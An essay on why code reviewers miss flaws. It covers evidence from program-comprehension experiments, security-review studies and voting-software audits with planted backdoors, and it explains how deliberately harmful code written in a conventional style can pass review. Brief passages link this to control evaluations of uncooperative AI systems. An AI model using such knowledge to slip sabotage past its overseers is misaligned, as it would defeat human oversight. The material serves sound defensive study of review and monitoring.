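# Conventional-looking code and what reviewers catch

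## What a code reviewer sees and what review is for

In code review, someone other than the author reads a change to a program, usually before the change becomes part of it. Most large software projects do this in some form. The practice descends from code inspection, a more formal procedure with structured meetings and fixed roles. In 2013, the software-engineering researchers Bacchelli and Bird described the modern version as informal, tool-based and regular, and *Code Review as Decision-Making* (2025) starts from that definition.

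Reviewers can't read every line with the same care, so they decide where to focus partly by how conventional the code looks. A change seems to need less attention if it has an ordinary purpose and follows the project's usual naming, layout and idioms. This habit mostly works when contributors are honest, but someone hiding harmful code can follow the same conventions. It is hard to measure how often conventional style is the reason harmful code passes review, because misplaced trust or lack of time can also cause reviewers to miss it.

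### One small patch

Developers of the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system, send each other changes by email. Each change is a patch, which lists lines to remove from the source code and lines to add. Once the project has recorded a patch in its history, people usually call it a commit. The kernel documentation's *Submitting patches* contains a model description for a very small patch. An earlier commit had removed an unnecessary function call from the video code and left behind an unused variable, "dev". The new patch deletes the variable. Even a patch this harmless has to go through further steps before it becomes part of the kernel.

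Someone submitting a kernel patch starts with the description, which has to persuade a busy stranger that there is a problem worth fixing. The description then explains the fix in plain English, so that the reviewer can compare what the code does with what the author intended. Each patch should solve only one problem. Next, the author runs a script that checks the patch against the kernel's style rules. A patch with basic style violations will be rejected by maintainers, "probably without even being read".

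The author then sends the patch to a public mailing list and to the maintainer of the video code, who has the authority to accept changes there. Comments usually take two or three weeks to arrive. A reviewer might ask whether some unusual configuration still needs the variable, and the author answers or sends a second version with a note on what changed. According to the Linux kernel documentation's *Followthrough*, few patches leave no room for improvement when first posted. A satisfied reviewer can add a "Reviewed-by" line, which by definition means that the reviewer has done a technical review and considers the patch worthwhile and free of known problems serious enough to keep it out, but doesn't guarantee that the code works.

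If the maintainer accepts the patch, it joins a collection that eventually goes to Linus Torvalds, the only person who can merge anything into the official kernel. He will probably never look at it. In *How the development process works*, part of the kernel's guide for new developers, Jonathan Corbet reports that of the more than 9,500 patches in one release, Torvalds picked 112 himself. For the rest he relied on the maintainers under him, who relied in turn on the maintainers under them. Kernel developers call this the chain of trust.

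Many other projects use a hosting site such as GitHub, where a contributor opens a pull request, which puts a patch, its description and the discussion about it on one page. Automatic tests usually run there too, feeding the program prepared inputs and comparing the results with the expected ones. *Accepting pull requests*, in the Python Developer's Guide, says that a maintainer should see that all the automatic checks pass and run the entire test suite before accepting a change to the Python programming language. When a patch deletes a variable, passing tests are good evidence that nothing broke, though they provide none about behaviour that nobody thought to test.

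Companies do much the same internally. In a book about its engineering practice, Google describes three approvals for each change. Another engineer confirms that the code does what its author claims, an owner of that part of the codebase agrees that it belongs there, and someone with a qualification called "readability" confirms that it follows the programming language's style and best practices. One reviewer often gives all three. An author who owns the directory and has readability needs approval from only one other engineer.

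Google considers it more important that code review keeps changes understandable to other engineers years later than that it checks correctness. Its list of benefits also includes shared ownership, the spread of knowledge and a historical record, but not catching hostile authors. Corbet puts more weight on defects, and writes in the Linux kernel documentation's *Introduction* that review often finds severe bugs and security problems, but he has in mind contributors who want their code to work. A process built for cooperating colleagues may still stop a saboteur, but nobody should assume that it does so reliably.

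### Why familiar-looking code gets less attention

Style rules exist for whoever has to maintain the code later. *Linux kernel coding style*, part of the kernel's documentation, opens by saying that style is very personal, then sets rules for "anything that I have to be able to maintain". Google makes the same case, noting that an engineer may write a piece of code once but others will read it dozens, hundreds or even thousands of times.

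Google also gives a reason for consistent style that counters the worry about tidy code. When all of a company's code looks alike, an engineer from another team can review it without being distracted by its layout, and can concentrate on whether it is correct. Reviewers may not actually use the saved attention that way.

The best direct evidence comes from *Will they like this?* (Hellendoorn, Devanbu and Bacchelli, 2015). The study used language models, which at the time were fairly simple statistical models of which symbols tend to follow which, to score how closely incoming changes resembled a project's existing code. Rejected changes resembled it significantly less than accepted ones did, and reviewers were more likely to review the less similar changes thoroughly. This is what one would expect if unfamiliar code attracts more attention. But the study also found that contributors conform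 more as they gain experience with a project, so familiar-looking changes also tend to come from people the reviewers know. The correlation alone can't separate the effect of familiar code from the effect of a familiar contributor.

However, *Does code quality affect pull request* (2020) examined pull requests to 28 Java projects with PMD, a tool that flags breaches of general coding rules, and found that these breaches had no influence on whether maintainers accepted a change. This may not conflict with the result from Hellendoorn and colleagues, who measured how closely code resembled one project's own habits. Acceptance also doesn't show how much scrutiny a change received, since a reviewer can spend an hour reviewing odd-looking code and then accept it.

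A reviewer with twenty minutes can reasonably start with the odd-looking parts. *On the "Naturalness" of Buggy Code* (2015) reports that language models rate buggy code as significantly more improbable than other code, and that inspecting the improbable lines first finds bugs about as well as two standard bug-finding tools do. But those bugs were mostly unintentional, and an honest author who is confused tends to write confused code. A dishonest author who knows exactly what the code does can choose how it looks, so it need not look odd to a reviewer.

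Reviewers may have less than twenty minutes. For *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*, Newman, Bird and colleagues (2026) surveyed 2,590 developers at a large multinational software company in July and August 2026 and interviewed 24 more. Of those who answered the relevant questions, 41% felt pressure to review faster at least half the time, and 35% said that at least half the time they reviewed less thoroughly than they wanted to. One interviewee said of colleagues in a rush that "they want an approval, they don't want a review".

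In the same survey, 40% of respondents said they encountered subtly incorrect code more often than before AI-assisted programming, while 26% said less often. There was no significant change for code that broke architectural or stylistic conventions (33% said more often, 34% less often). These are impressions rather than measurements, but if they are right, subtle errors became more common while code followed conventions about as well as before, which made style a slightly worse guide to where the problems are.

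### Mistakes, backdoors and what the text can't show

The leftover variable in the kernel's video code was presumably an honest mistake and did no significant harm, but some honest mistakes are much worse. *Why Security Defects Go Unnoticed during Code Reviews?* (Paul, Turzo and Bosu, 2021) defines a vulnerability as a flaw that an attacker could exploit to do something unauthorised. The definition applies whether or not the flaw was intended.

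A backdoor is hidden functionality that gives access or privileges to someone who knows about it. A sabotaged contribution is a change that appears to do its task but that its author deliberately made harmful. The harm might be a backdoor or a flaw that needs no intruder, such as a calculation that silently gives the wrong result.

A reviewer often cannot tell sabotage from a mistake by reading the code. In the programming language C, one equals sign stores a value and two equals signs compare values, and programmers have long mixed them up by accident. In a line that checks permissions, this slip looks the same whether its author was tired or hostile. Wheeler (2020), in *Initial Analysis of Underhanded Source Code*, a study for the US Institute for Defense Analyses, collected public examples of deliberately deceptive code and found that many exploited common mistakes. Evidence of intent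 has to come from outside the code, such as from the author's other contributions or responses to questions. A reviewer can reject the flaw without knowing the intent behind it, but intent becomes urgent afterwards, when the project has to decide how far to trust the author's other contributions.

Wheeler studied underhanded code, which is source code that is deliberately harmful but looks harmless to a reader. He left out obfuscated code, which is visibly hard to understand. A reviewer can see that something is hidden in obfuscated code and reject it for that reason, without working out what it does. Underhanded code doesn't look suspicious, so a reviewer's sense of what looks normal matters most when reviewing it.

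Two automatic checks, static analysis and fuzzing, rely less on that sense. Static analysis examines source code without running it, for instance to find unused variables or functions that often cause memory errors. Fuzzing runs a program on many generated inputs to find crashes and other misbehaviour.

Judging any check, human or automatic, requires both its detection rate (the share of harmful changes it flags) and its false-alarm rate (the share of harmless changes it flags). A check that flags every change has a perfect detection rate but is useless. Corbet puts a typical kernel release at about 13,000 changes, so a false-alarm rate of 5% would send about 650 harmless changes per release back for a closer look, and quite possibly no harmful ones. The same trade-off arises in control evaluations, which test whether oversight would catch harmful actions by an AI system assumed to be uncooperative.

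### Four explanations for a missed flaw

When a flaw gets into a program despite review, the explanation is usually one or more of these:

1. The code looked normal, so the reviewer didn't look hard.
2. The reviewer trusted the author.
3. The reviewer lacked the time or the expertise to see the problem.
4. Nobody reviewed that part.

Paul and colleagues offer the most detailed test of several of these on real code. They compared 516 code reviews from Chromium OS, an open-source operating system, in which someone caught a security flaw with 374 in which the reviewers approved code containing one. Results varied widely by type of flaw. Reviewers caught all 53 uses of functions known to be dangerous and 73 of 83 race conditions, which are errors in the timing of simultaneous operations. They caught only 9 of 81 failures to check input properly and 3 of 65 cases in which the program used a resource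 after releasing it. The researchers assembled caught and missed flaws separately, and neither group includes flaws that nobody has found yet, so these figures are not strictly detection rates. Reviewers did well when a few lines revealed the problem, but badly when they would have had to run the code or understand a much larger part of the system.

That fits a shortage of time or expertise, as do other results in the study. Reviewers missed more when a change touched more directories and caught more when the review took longer. Oddly, reviewers with more reviewing experience missed more. Perhaps the most experienced are also the most overloaded, though the study doesn't establish that.

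The Chromium OS data give little support to the idea that reviewers miss flaws because they trust the author. The researchers suspected that experienced authors might face less scrutiny, but an author's experience made no significant difference to whether reviewers caught the flaw. Pairs of people who had reviewed each other's work more often also caught more flaws together, whereas careless trust would have led them to catch fewer. Still, many developers say that how closely they review a change depends on how much they trust its author. One told Newman and colleagues that they used to review people less rigorously if their code typically worked. Now they give every change the scrutiny they would give an intern's, because they can't tell how closely an author has engaged with AI-written code. The Chromium OS flaws were also, as far as anyone knows, honest mistakes, so averages over ordinary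 contributors may reveal little about how reviewers would handle an author who deliberately earns their trust in order to exploit it.

None of the 18 attributes in that study measured how conventional the code looked, so the study can't show whether appearance matters. It also couldn't test the possibility that nobody looked at the code, since every change in it had gone through review. Gaps in review coverage do occur. *A Systematic Literature Review and Taxonomy of Modern Code Review* (2021) describes developers who have limited time to review and whose managers' policies steer them towards production code rather than test code. In the survey by Newman and colleagues, 15% of respondents said that, at least half the time, changes they wanted to review were merged before they could review them, although someone else may have read those changes.

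In principle, an experiment could separate these explanations. Researchers could keep the flaw and vary the style of the code around it to test the effect of appearance, then keep the code and vary the name on it to test the effect of trust. Giving reviewers extra hours or using a specialist reviewer would show how much time and expertise matter. Real incidents rarely allow this separation, because a trusted contributor usually writes in the house style and sends work to people who are short of time. But records of who read what can often show early on whether appearance could have mattered, since a file's tidy style can't have misled reviewers who never opened it.

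## Experiments on reading familiar and unfamiliar code, from 1983

Programmers with some experience read code by recognising familiar chunks, such as the few lines that add up a list of numbers, rather than going symbol by symbol. They rely on memory for what those chunks normally do. Psychologists had already found that people remember a story better when it follows a familiar outline, and in the early 1980s a group at Yale University tested whether something similar holds for programs.

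### Programming plans

Soloway, Ehrlich and Gold (1983), in *Reading A Program Is Like Reading A Story (Well, Almost)*, called these familiar chunks programming plans, meaning stock ways of doing common jobs. One plan reads numbers in a loop (a stretch of code that repeats) and keeps a running total. Another, the skip guard, checks a value and skips the main calculation if that value would spoil it, for instance by causing a division by zero. Variables have stock roles too. A counter and a running total both start at zero, but the counter rises by one each time round the loop, while the running total rises by whatever number has just come in. The computer treats both as ordinary variables, but programmers tell them apart by their purpose.

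In 1984 Soloway and Ehrlich, in *Empirical Studies of Programming Knowledge*, added "rules of programming discourse", the conventions that govern how programmers combine plans into whole programs. One such convention is that a variable's name should describe what it holds. A program that ignores this convention can still be correct, since names don't affect the result, but other people will probably misread it.

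The 1983 paper illustrates how far a program can depart from the usual plans and still work. Its example reads numbers until someone types 99999, then prints their average. The 99999 is only a signal to stop, so it mustn't affect the average. The most conventional version checks for 99999 before each round of the loop. A less typical version checks at the end of each round and uses an if statement to skip the arithmetic when the number is 99999. The oddest version adds 99999 to the total like any other number, but starts the total at −99999 to cancel it out. The researchers called this "a very curious construction". They judged what was typical from textbooks and their own teaching rather than by measuring it, though few programmers would dispute that the last version is unusual.

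### The missing line

The researchers then removed one line from each of two programs of this kind, a conventional one called Alpha and an unconventional one called Beta. They gave Alpha to one group and Beta to the other. The 91 participants had all finished, or nearly finished, at least two semesters of programming. Without being told what the program was for, they had to fill in the line they thought completed it most reasonably.

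In both programs the missing line sets the starting value of Count, which records how many numbers have come in. Alpha has a skip guard that keeps 99999 out of the arithmetic, so the missing line should be Count := 0, the usual starting value for nearly all counters. Beta has no guard. It adds 99999 to Sum and increases Count for it, so both variables have to start too low to make up for the extra item. The line just above the blank starts Sum at −99999, so the missing line has to be Count := -1.

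This is what happens when someone types 10, then 20, then 99999:

| | Alpha, Count starts at 0 | Beta, Count starts at −1 | Beta, Count starts at 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | Sum 0, Count 0 | Sum −99999, Count −1 | Sum −99999, Count 0 |
| After 10 | Sum 10, Count 1 | Sum −99989, Count 0 | Sum −99989, Count 1 |
| After 20 | Sum 30, Count 2 | Sum −99969, Count 1 | Sum −99969, Count 2 |
| After 99999 | Sum 30, Count 2 | Sum 30, Count 2 | Sum 30, Count 3 |
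| Average | 15 | 15 | 10 |

With the expected line in place, Beta runs without any error message and prints the wrong average.

On Alpha, 37 of 47 people (79%) gave the right line, compared with 3 of 44 (7%) on Beta, a difference very unlikely to be due to chance (chi-squared 47.7, p < 0.001). One sentence in the paper mistakenly reports more correct answers for Beta. The results table and the rest of the argument show the opposite, and the counts in the table reproduce the reported chi-squared value.

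The people who got Beta wrong had a strong hint directly above the blank, where the total started at −99999, which hardly anyone would do without a reason. They don't seem to have spent long on it. Wrong answers on Beta took 2.42 minutes on average, only slightly longer than the 2.26 minutes for right answers on Alpha. Right answers on Beta took 3.98 minutes, but that average is weak evidence because it comes from only three people. Most participants probably took Beta for an ordinary averaging program and filled in the line they would expect there. The paper doesn't break down the wrong answers, so it isn't certain how many were Count := 0.

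Beta has fewer lines and less nesting than Alpha and is the easier of the two by standard measures of complexity, so its size can't explain the result. But Beta is harder in another way, because participants had to work out the trick with 99999 to write Count := -1. In Alpha, they could write Count := 0 out of habit, without understanding the program at all, so habit may account for some of Alpha's 79%.

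### From a missing line to a missed flaw

Soloway and Ehrlich reported two more studies in 1984, and both supported the idea that experts use plans and rules of discourse. According to *Mental Representations of Programs by Novices and Experts* (Fix, Wiedenbeck and Scholtz, 1993), programs that departed from the usual plans disrupted experienced programmers' comprehension in these studies.

Fix and colleagues tested 20 professionals and 20 students who had just finished a first programming course. Everyone studied a 135-line program for 15 minutes, then answered questions about it from memory. Asked what short pieces of the program did, the professionals named an average of 3.7 out of 4 moderately complex patterns, such as a sorting routine, and the students 1.7. The groups did not differ significantly on the simplest patterns, such as adding one to a counter. So programmers do seem to learn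 to recognise more patterns with experience.

The students described the program's overall goals almost as well as the professionals did (5.5 against 6.15 out of 7), but did much worse at explaining how two particular procedures served those goals (2.8 against 5.2 out of 7). The program's descriptive names and normal indentation were apparently enough to give even a beginner the general idea. Fix and colleagues also cite earlier work by Pennington, who found that the most skilled programmers tied their guesses about a program's purpose to specific code. Some less skilled professionals guessed from cues such as variable names and never really checked, a habit that would make it easy for a good name to mislead a reviewer.

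Still, none of these experiments shows that readers overlook flaws in conventional code. The fill-in task had no wrong line to notice. Participants had to produce a line, while a reviewer has to judge one that somebody else wrote. Strong expectations could affect that judgement in either direction, and the 1983 results are consistent with both. A line that breaks a familiar pattern might stand out, or the reviewer might see what ought to be there and miss the error, as people do with their own typing mistakes.

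If anything, the experiments support writing conventional code, because people understood it better. A project that wants its reviewers to find mistakes shouldn't make them puzzle through unconventional programs like Beta.

There is also some doubt about how much of a programmer's skill plans can explain. In *Knowledge restructuring and the development of expertise in computer programming*, a doctoral thesis with eight experiments, Davies (1992) argued that experts reorganise their plans as well as collecting more of them than beginners do, and that the notation of the language and the text in front of them shape how they work. If so, a reviewer's expectations depend on more than whether a piece of code matches a stored pattern.

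### Whether maintainers accept conforming code more readily

Even if reviewers accept conforming code more readily in real reviews, they don't necessarily miss more flaws in it. Conforming code may contain fewer flaws, in which case reviewers are right to accept it more often.

*Learning Natural Coding Conventions* (2014) found that roughly a third of code reviews contained feedback about following coding conventions, which it defines as restrictions, beyond those of the language's grammar, on how people write code. It also cites a case where formatting affected reliability, a flaw in how Apple's software handled the certificates that identify secure websites. A duplicated line had the same indentation as the line above it, which ran only under a certain condition. The duplicate looked conditional too, but it ran every time and skipped the rest of the check.

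Hellendoorn and colleagues compared accepted and rejected changes because GitHub reviewers had named conformity to the project's style as one of their top priorities in a survey. Their result supports the claim about acceptance, but it can't separate the effect of familiar code from the effect of familiar contributors.

Zou, Xuan and colleagues (2019), in *How does code style inconsistency affect pull request integration?*, collected 50,092 closed pull requests from 117 Java projects on GitHub. They drew up 37 yes-or-no style rules, such as a maximum line length of 100 characters and a standard pattern of capital letters for class names. An automatic style checker compared each modified file before and after the change. If any file started or stopped obeying a rule, the pull request counted as inconsistent on that rule. Its inconsistency score was the number of such rules, from 0 to 37.

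Most contributors conformed fairly well. The median score was 1, and three quarters of the pull requests scored 3 or less, though one reached 28. Overlong lines were the most common problem, affecting almost 30% of pull requests. The share of pull requests with a perfect score ranged from about 16% to 79% across projects. Of the 20 projects with the highest shares, 17 had an explicit style policy. Such a policy may include a tool that checks style automatically, and tidy layout then shows little more than that the author ran it.

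The researchers estimated the effect on acceptance with a statistical model that also allowed for eight other factors, including the size of the change and the age of the project. Another was the number of the author's earlier pull requests that the project had merged, a rough stand-in for how well the maintainers knew the author. After allowing for these factors, inconsistent pull requests were still slightly less likely to be merged and took slightly longer to close. This is some of the better evidence that style itself matters for acceptance. The projects merged about 82% of pull requests overall, so they presumably merged most of the inconsistent ones too.

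The score is also crude. A contributor who cleans up an old violation gets the same mark as one who introduces a new violation, and a file that already has one overlong line can gain fifty more without changing the score. Both problems would tend to hide a real effect, so the true effect may be somewhat larger than the measured one.

Lenarduzzi, Nikkola and colleagues (2020) found no such effect in 28 Java projects. Their study covered 4.7 million breaches of general coding rules in about 36,000 pull requests, not departures from a project's own style, so it doesn't contradict this result.

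None of these studies shows whether reviewers miss more flaws in conforming code, because none recorded which accepted changes later turned out to be harmful. Closing times don't help much either, because an untidy pull request might stay open longer while someone reads it closely or while its author fixes the spacing.

### How many developers find a security flaw

Researchers need changes with known flaws to measure what reviewers miss. *Why Don't Developers Detect Improper Input Validation?* (Braz, Fregnan and colleagues, 2021) reported an online experiment that used such changes, with 146 participants, 105 of whom had at least three years of professional experience. Each reviewed about 140 lines of Java code for managing employees' holidays. The invitation described a study of code review and didn't mention security.

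Each participant received one of two versions of the code, both with a flaw in how they handled input. The version given to 80 people inserted text from the user directly into a database command, so an attacker could alter the command. This flaw, called SQL injection, is one of the best known in software. The version given to the other 66 people let employees buy extra days of holiday without checking that the number of days was positive, so anyone who entered a negative number would receive money instead of paying it. Checking the input before using it would fix both flaws.

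Far more people found the SQL injection (52 of 80, or 65%) than the holiday flaw (14 of 66, or 21%, although the paper's text prints 18%).

This looks a lot like the use of programming plans, except that the stock pattern here is one of bad code. Participants who caught the SQL injection often explained that it was common and easy to notice, and one called it a "school example". The holiday calculation has no such warning sign. It multiplies the number of days by a price, as a reader would expect, and its fault is a missing check. Of the code in these experiments, it comes closest to a harmful change that looks ordinary. The result supports the claim that reviewers miss flaws with no familiar warning sign. It doesn't show that a more conventional style would have made the same flaw harder to find, because the two groups were looking for different flaws in code of much the same style.

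The researchers had also planted an ordinary bug, which 76 of the 146 participants found. Finding it didn't significantly predict who would find the security flaw, so carelessness isn't a good explanation for missing the flaw.

Next, Braz and colleagues told everyone that the change contained a vulnerability, without saying what kind, and invited those who had missed it to look again. This time, 13 of the 28 people who had missed the SQL injection found it, compared with only 7 of the 52 who had missed the holiday flaw. Sixty people, 41% of the total, missed the flaw both times. One participant who succeeded on the second attempt explained, "At first I was looking mainly for good programming practices".

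The warning may not be the only cause of the improvement. People who looked again also had more time, and they had just answered a set of questions about security. No comparison group took a second look without a warning.

Braz, Aeberhard and colleagues (2022), in *Less is More*, dealt with this by randomly assigning 150 developers to four groups, each of which reviewed a change once. The change was 160 lines of Java for registering users of a web service, and it contained two flaws. When a database error occurred, the code wrote the user's email address and unencrypted password to a log file. It also protected passwords with MD5, an outdated method that attackers can break quickly. All participants were told that the code compiled and passed its tests. One group received no further guidance, and the other three were told to focus on security. Two of those three also received a checklist,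 one a general list of 22 items and the other a list of seven items that all applied to this change.

| Group | Found the password in the log | Found the use of MD5 |
|---|---|---|
| No security instruction | 1 of 33 (3%) | 7 of 33 (21%) |
| Security instruction | 19 of 41 (46%) | 25 of 41 (61%) |
| Instruction and general checklist | 16 of 35 (46%) | 20 of 35 (57%) |
| Instruction and tailored checklist | 19 of 41 (46%) | 28 of 41 (68%) |

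A one-sentence instruction had a very large effect, and the checklists added no significant further improvement. The paper's summary gives the effect of instruction as "eight times", but that figure is a ratio of odds, where the odds are the number of people who found a flaw divided by the number who didn't. The percentages in the table are easier to interpret.

The uninstructed reviewers had often focused on something other than security. One admitted to "optimizing for code structure/readability/architecture instead of security", and another assumed that someone else would do a separate security assessment. Lack of knowledge also mattered, and was the most common reason uninstructed participants gave for missing MD5. Two security engineers who tried the task before the experiment pointed out both flaws, but this is weak evidence because there were only two of them and they knew the review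 was about security. The 2007 review of a voting program called Pvote was a harder test of specialists.

Ordinary reviews probably resemble the uninstructed group more than the others. Braz and Bacchelli (2022) interviewed 10 developers and surveyed 182 about security in code review, and most didn't immediately mention security as something they focus on. *Why Don't Developers Detect Improper Input Validation?* cites a finding that only about 1% of review comments in Chromium, the open-source project behind Google's Chrome browser, concern possible security flaws. That is far below the third of reviews that contain feedback on conventions, though the comparison is rough because one figure counts comments, the other counts whole reviews, and they come from different projects.

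This evidence makes it plausible that reviewers are more likely to miss a flaw in tidy code. A reviewer who is mainly checking readability may approve a change because it is readable. But the experiments on security instructions varied what reviewers were looking for and did not vary the style of the code. They support the claim that attention affects what reviewers catch, and only indirectly the claim that reviewers miss more flaws in conforming code.

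The results also don't show how often the same instruction would lead reviewers to reject a harmless change, because every participant in both experiments received a flawed one. In an earlier experiment that Braz and colleagues cite, researchers hired 30 developers to review a small web application with seven known vulnerabilities. Nobody found all seven, and more experienced reviewers weren't necessarily more accurate. The developers who reported more real vulnerabilities also tended to report more false ones, which gives some reason for concern that extra suspicion would do the same.

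## Voting-software audits with planted flaws, 2003 to 2007

Reviewers who expect tampering ought to do better than the developers in the experiments by Braz and colleagues, who had no reason to suspect it. Two exercises with voting software, one at Rice University in 2003 and one by researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, in 2007, give some idea of how much better.

After the disputed US presidential election of 2000, many election officials turned to machines that recorded votes only electronically. By 2006, electronic machines accounted for 41% of US votes, according to *Hack-a-vote* (2008), a Rice University press release. A programmer who rigged a machine that kept only electronic records could change a result, and there would be no paper ballots to recount.

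### Hack-a-Vote

Dan Wallach, a computer scientist at Rice, and several colleagues wrote Hack-a-Vote, a simplified voting program of about 2,000 lines of Java, to show how easily someone could rig such software. In autumn 2003 they used it as coursework in a graduate computer security class, and they published the results in 2004. Twelve students worked in pairs. For two weeks, each pair played developers whom a shady organisation had paid to rig an election without getting caught. Each pair then acted as auditors, with one week to look for anything wrong in altered versions from two other pairs, chosen at random.

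The rules forbade the auditors to compare an altered version with the original. A standard tool that lists every line that differs between two files would have shown them the changes. The organisers thought a real auditor of a voting system might not have a clean copy to compare. They relied on the university's honour code to enforce the rule.

Broadly, each alteration changed the vote totals, bypassed the codes that limited each voter to one vote, exposed how people had voted, or stopped the machine from working.

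Two pairs audited each altered version. At least one pair found each alteration, except one that stopped the machine from working. About two-thirds of the alterations were found by both pairs. On average, a single pair therefore found roughly 80%, which is the two-thirds that both pairs found plus half of nearly all the rest.

That is much better than most of the results for uninstructed reviewers, but the auditors had several advantages. They knew the original program, so they could compare the altered versions with it from memory. The program was short, clean and well commented, and the organisers didn't allow drastic changes such as rewriting a major part of it. The auditors also knew that the other pairs had been trying to rig it. However, they had only a week to audit two versions while attending other courses.

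Real voting software was much larger. The program in machines made by Diebold, a large manufacturer, had more than 50,000 lines. An employee of a company that had reviewed it guessed that malicious code hidden there would have a 99.9% chance of going undetected. The Hack-a-Vote results don't contradict this guess, because the students weren't asked to audit anything of that size. In the 2008 press release, Wallach reported that students "often, but not always" found the changes, and he saw little reason to believe that the official certification of real machines would catch them.

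"Found" also slightly overstates some of the 2003 results, because in a few cases the auditors noticed that something was wrong but misjudged what it would do. That is enough for a reviewer who can reject a proposed change, but less useful to someone who has to decide whether last month's election result was sound.

The exercise also gives no false-alarm rate, because every version the students audited had been tampered with. Kelliher's *Semester Project*, a later assignment at Goucher College in Maryland, asked students to build their own voting systems in two versions, one clean and one with a backdoor. Each group of auditors then received two systems, only one of which contained a backdoor. Part of the grade depended on how natural the code looked, and Kelliher warned that deliberate obfuscation would raise alarms. This design could measure false alarms and compare them with how natural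 each system looked, but the assignment gives no results.

### Odd code and missing code

Some pairs of Rice auditors began with the largest file, while others began with code that looked unusual or unexpected. Starting with unusual code could let conventional-looking code through, yet some pairs did this even though they knew the code was hostile. The published results don't show which approach found more flaws.

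Wallach later described a different pattern, in which auditors were more likely to find added code than to notice that code had been removed (Youngblood, 2008, *Course investigates vote tampering*, in Rice's student newspaper). This is a teacher's impression rather than a measurement, but reviewers of the holiday program and of Chromium OS also had trouble noticing missing checks. When a line is missing, nothing on the page looks wrong, so the reader has to work out that it should be there.

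Hack-a-Vote resembles the inspection of a finished product more than everyday code review, because its auditors had a complete program and no earlier version to compare it with. The removed code they had difficulty noticing may be easier to notice in an ordinary patch, which shows reviewers the deleted lines. But if a programmer adding a feature never wrote a necessary check, the patch has no deleted line to show.

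### Three flaws in 100 lines

Ka-Ping Yee, a doctoral student at Berkeley, wrote a voting program called Pvote with reviewers in mind. It had 460 lines of Python, less than a quarter of the length of Hack-a-Vote. In 2007 volunteer experts reviewed it over several days, spending part of the review searching for flaws that Yee and a thesis adviser, David Wagner, had planted. In *how reliably do audits spot backdoors?*, a message to a cryptography mailing list, Frantz (2013) quoted the passage of Yee's dissertation that describes the search.

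Yee and Wagner planted three flaws, which they expected to be easy, medium and hard to find. They chose each flaw so that a dishonest insider could conceivably use it to influence an election. All three were in the same 100 lines, the part of the program with the most interesting logic. The reviewers knew which lines to search but not how many flaws there were.

Wagner described the arrangements in more detail in *RSA is dead* (Wagner, 2013), a post that kept the title of an earlier discussion and invited readers of the same mailing list to try a reconstructed version. The reviewers had an outline of the program's design principles and a detailed written argument for why the unaltered program was secure, and they could question Yee and Wagner as they worked. Running the program in the usual way wouldn't have helped much, because its designers had aimed for it to pass the standard pre-election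 test, in which officials cast sample ballots and check the totals.

The search took place on the third and fourth days of the review:

| Reviewer | Easy flaw | Medium flaw | Hard flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dan Sandler (day 3) | Found within about 70 minutes | Found within about 70 minutes | Not found |
| Yoshi Kohno (days 3 and 4) | Found after about 4 hours | Not found | Not found |
| Mark Miller (day 3) | Found after about 4 hours | Not found | Not found |
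| Ian Goldberg (day 4) | Found within about 2 hours | Not found | Not found |

The results matched the planters' difficulty ratings. All four reviewers found the easy flaw, only Sandler found the medium one, and nobody found the hard one. Sandler found two flaws in less time than anyone else needed to find one, and the dissertation mentions alongside this result that Sandler knew Python very well. The other reviewers were also experienced. Kohno, for instance, had been the lead author of an earlier analysis that found serious security problems in Diebold's voting system.

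The reviewers spent a total of about 20 hours on these 100 lines, or 12 minutes a line. Someone who reviews a 100-line change in 20 minutes spends 12 seconds a line, one-sixtieth as long. At the Pvote reviewers' pace, the change of about 140 lines in one of the experiments by Braz and colleagues would have taken 28 hours to review, and Diebold's 50,000 lines would have taken 10,000 hours, or about five years for one person working full-time. The Diebold estimate is probably too low, since the parts of a large program can affect each other in more ways.

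Four reviewers and three flaws are too few to give a useful detection rate. If each reviewer independently had a 30% chance of finding the hard flaw, all four would still miss it about a quarter of the time, so their failure doesn't prove that it was nearly impossible to find. A fifth reviewer might have found it in an hour. Still, the result shows that several capable people can know roughly where a flaw is, look for it for hours and miss it.

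It also gives some reason to be careful with the Hack-a-Vote results. Some flaws are hard for everyone to find, and a saboteur has good reason to prefer them. A second audit therefore catches less than it would if different pairs of auditors missed flaws independently. With independent misses, two pairs that each found 80% of alterations would together miss only about 4%.

### Distrust, fatigue and motivation

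Yee and Wagner wanted to imitate an attack by an insider, so they warned the reviewers to treat them as untrusted adversaries who might not always tell the truth. Because checking every answer would have used up the limited time, they promised to answer truthfully any factual question that the reviewers could in principle check mechanically or look up elsewhere, such as how Python works or what the program does when it runs.

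The reviewers found it hard to stay distrustful while talking with the author, even though they had agreed to an exercise that required it. In an ordinary project, nobody has told the reviewer to be suspicious, and treating a colleague as a possible saboteur would be rude and tiring. This suggests that trust might lead a reviewer to miss a flaw even when the author has no long record of good work, because an hour of friendly, competent answers may be enough to create that trust.

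But contact with the author is also useful. Wagner thought that answering the reviewers' questions had helped them understand the code quickly, and he apologised that people trying the 2013 version would not have this help. Familiarity was also associated with better results in the Chromium OS study. Talking to the author helps a reviewer find honest mistakes, but it also gives a dishonest author a chance to seem reasonable. A project could try to keep the benefit and reduce this risk by having a second reviewer read the code without speaking to the author, though neither exercise tested this.

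The reviewers also felt that they became too tired to continue before they had examined the code closely enough. The average of 12 minutes a line may therefore overstate how thorough the review was, since an hour late in the day was probably less productive than an hour in the morning. Kohno came back for the fourth day and found nothing new. That is only one person's result, but it is consistent with diminishing returns from more hours by the same reader. Adding fresh reviewers may catch more flaws than asking the existing ones to continue, especially if the new ones know the programming language as well as Sandler did.

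The reviewers also noted that knowing there was a flaw sharply increased their motivation. Ordinary reviewers don't know this, and usually there is no sabotage to find, so a reviewer who has read a hundred harmless changes has little reason to spend four hours on the next one. The large effect of a security instruction in the experiment by Braz and colleagues also suggests that expectations affect reviewers, although those developers did not know for certain that there was a flaw. The Pvote observations are weaker evidence, because they come from a handful of people and no comparison group searched without knowing there was a flaw. Still, both voting exercises probably make reviewers look better than they would be in ordinary work, and so would a test of AI oversight that told its reviewers to expect sabotage.

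### Whether more reading would have been enough

Some readers of the mailing list doubted that the Pvote result was so worrying. Cox (2013) argued in a reply that the flaws would not have survived a year of open-source review, since they were confined to 100 lines. Cox also suspected that the outcome would have differed if Wagner had been looking for the flaws rather than planting them. Frantz replied that some of the reviewers were very good at finding obscure flaws, and called it "quite scary" that they had found so few.

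Cox may well be right about 100 lines that many people keep reading for a year. But publishing code only makes it possible for people to read it. The reviewers of Pvote knew from the start which 100 lines mattered, and nobody marks those lines in a real project. A year is also too long if the program will run an election next month. The point about Wagner is plausible, since Sandler did so much better than the others, but it isn't very reassuring, because a project can't have its best possible reviewer read every change.

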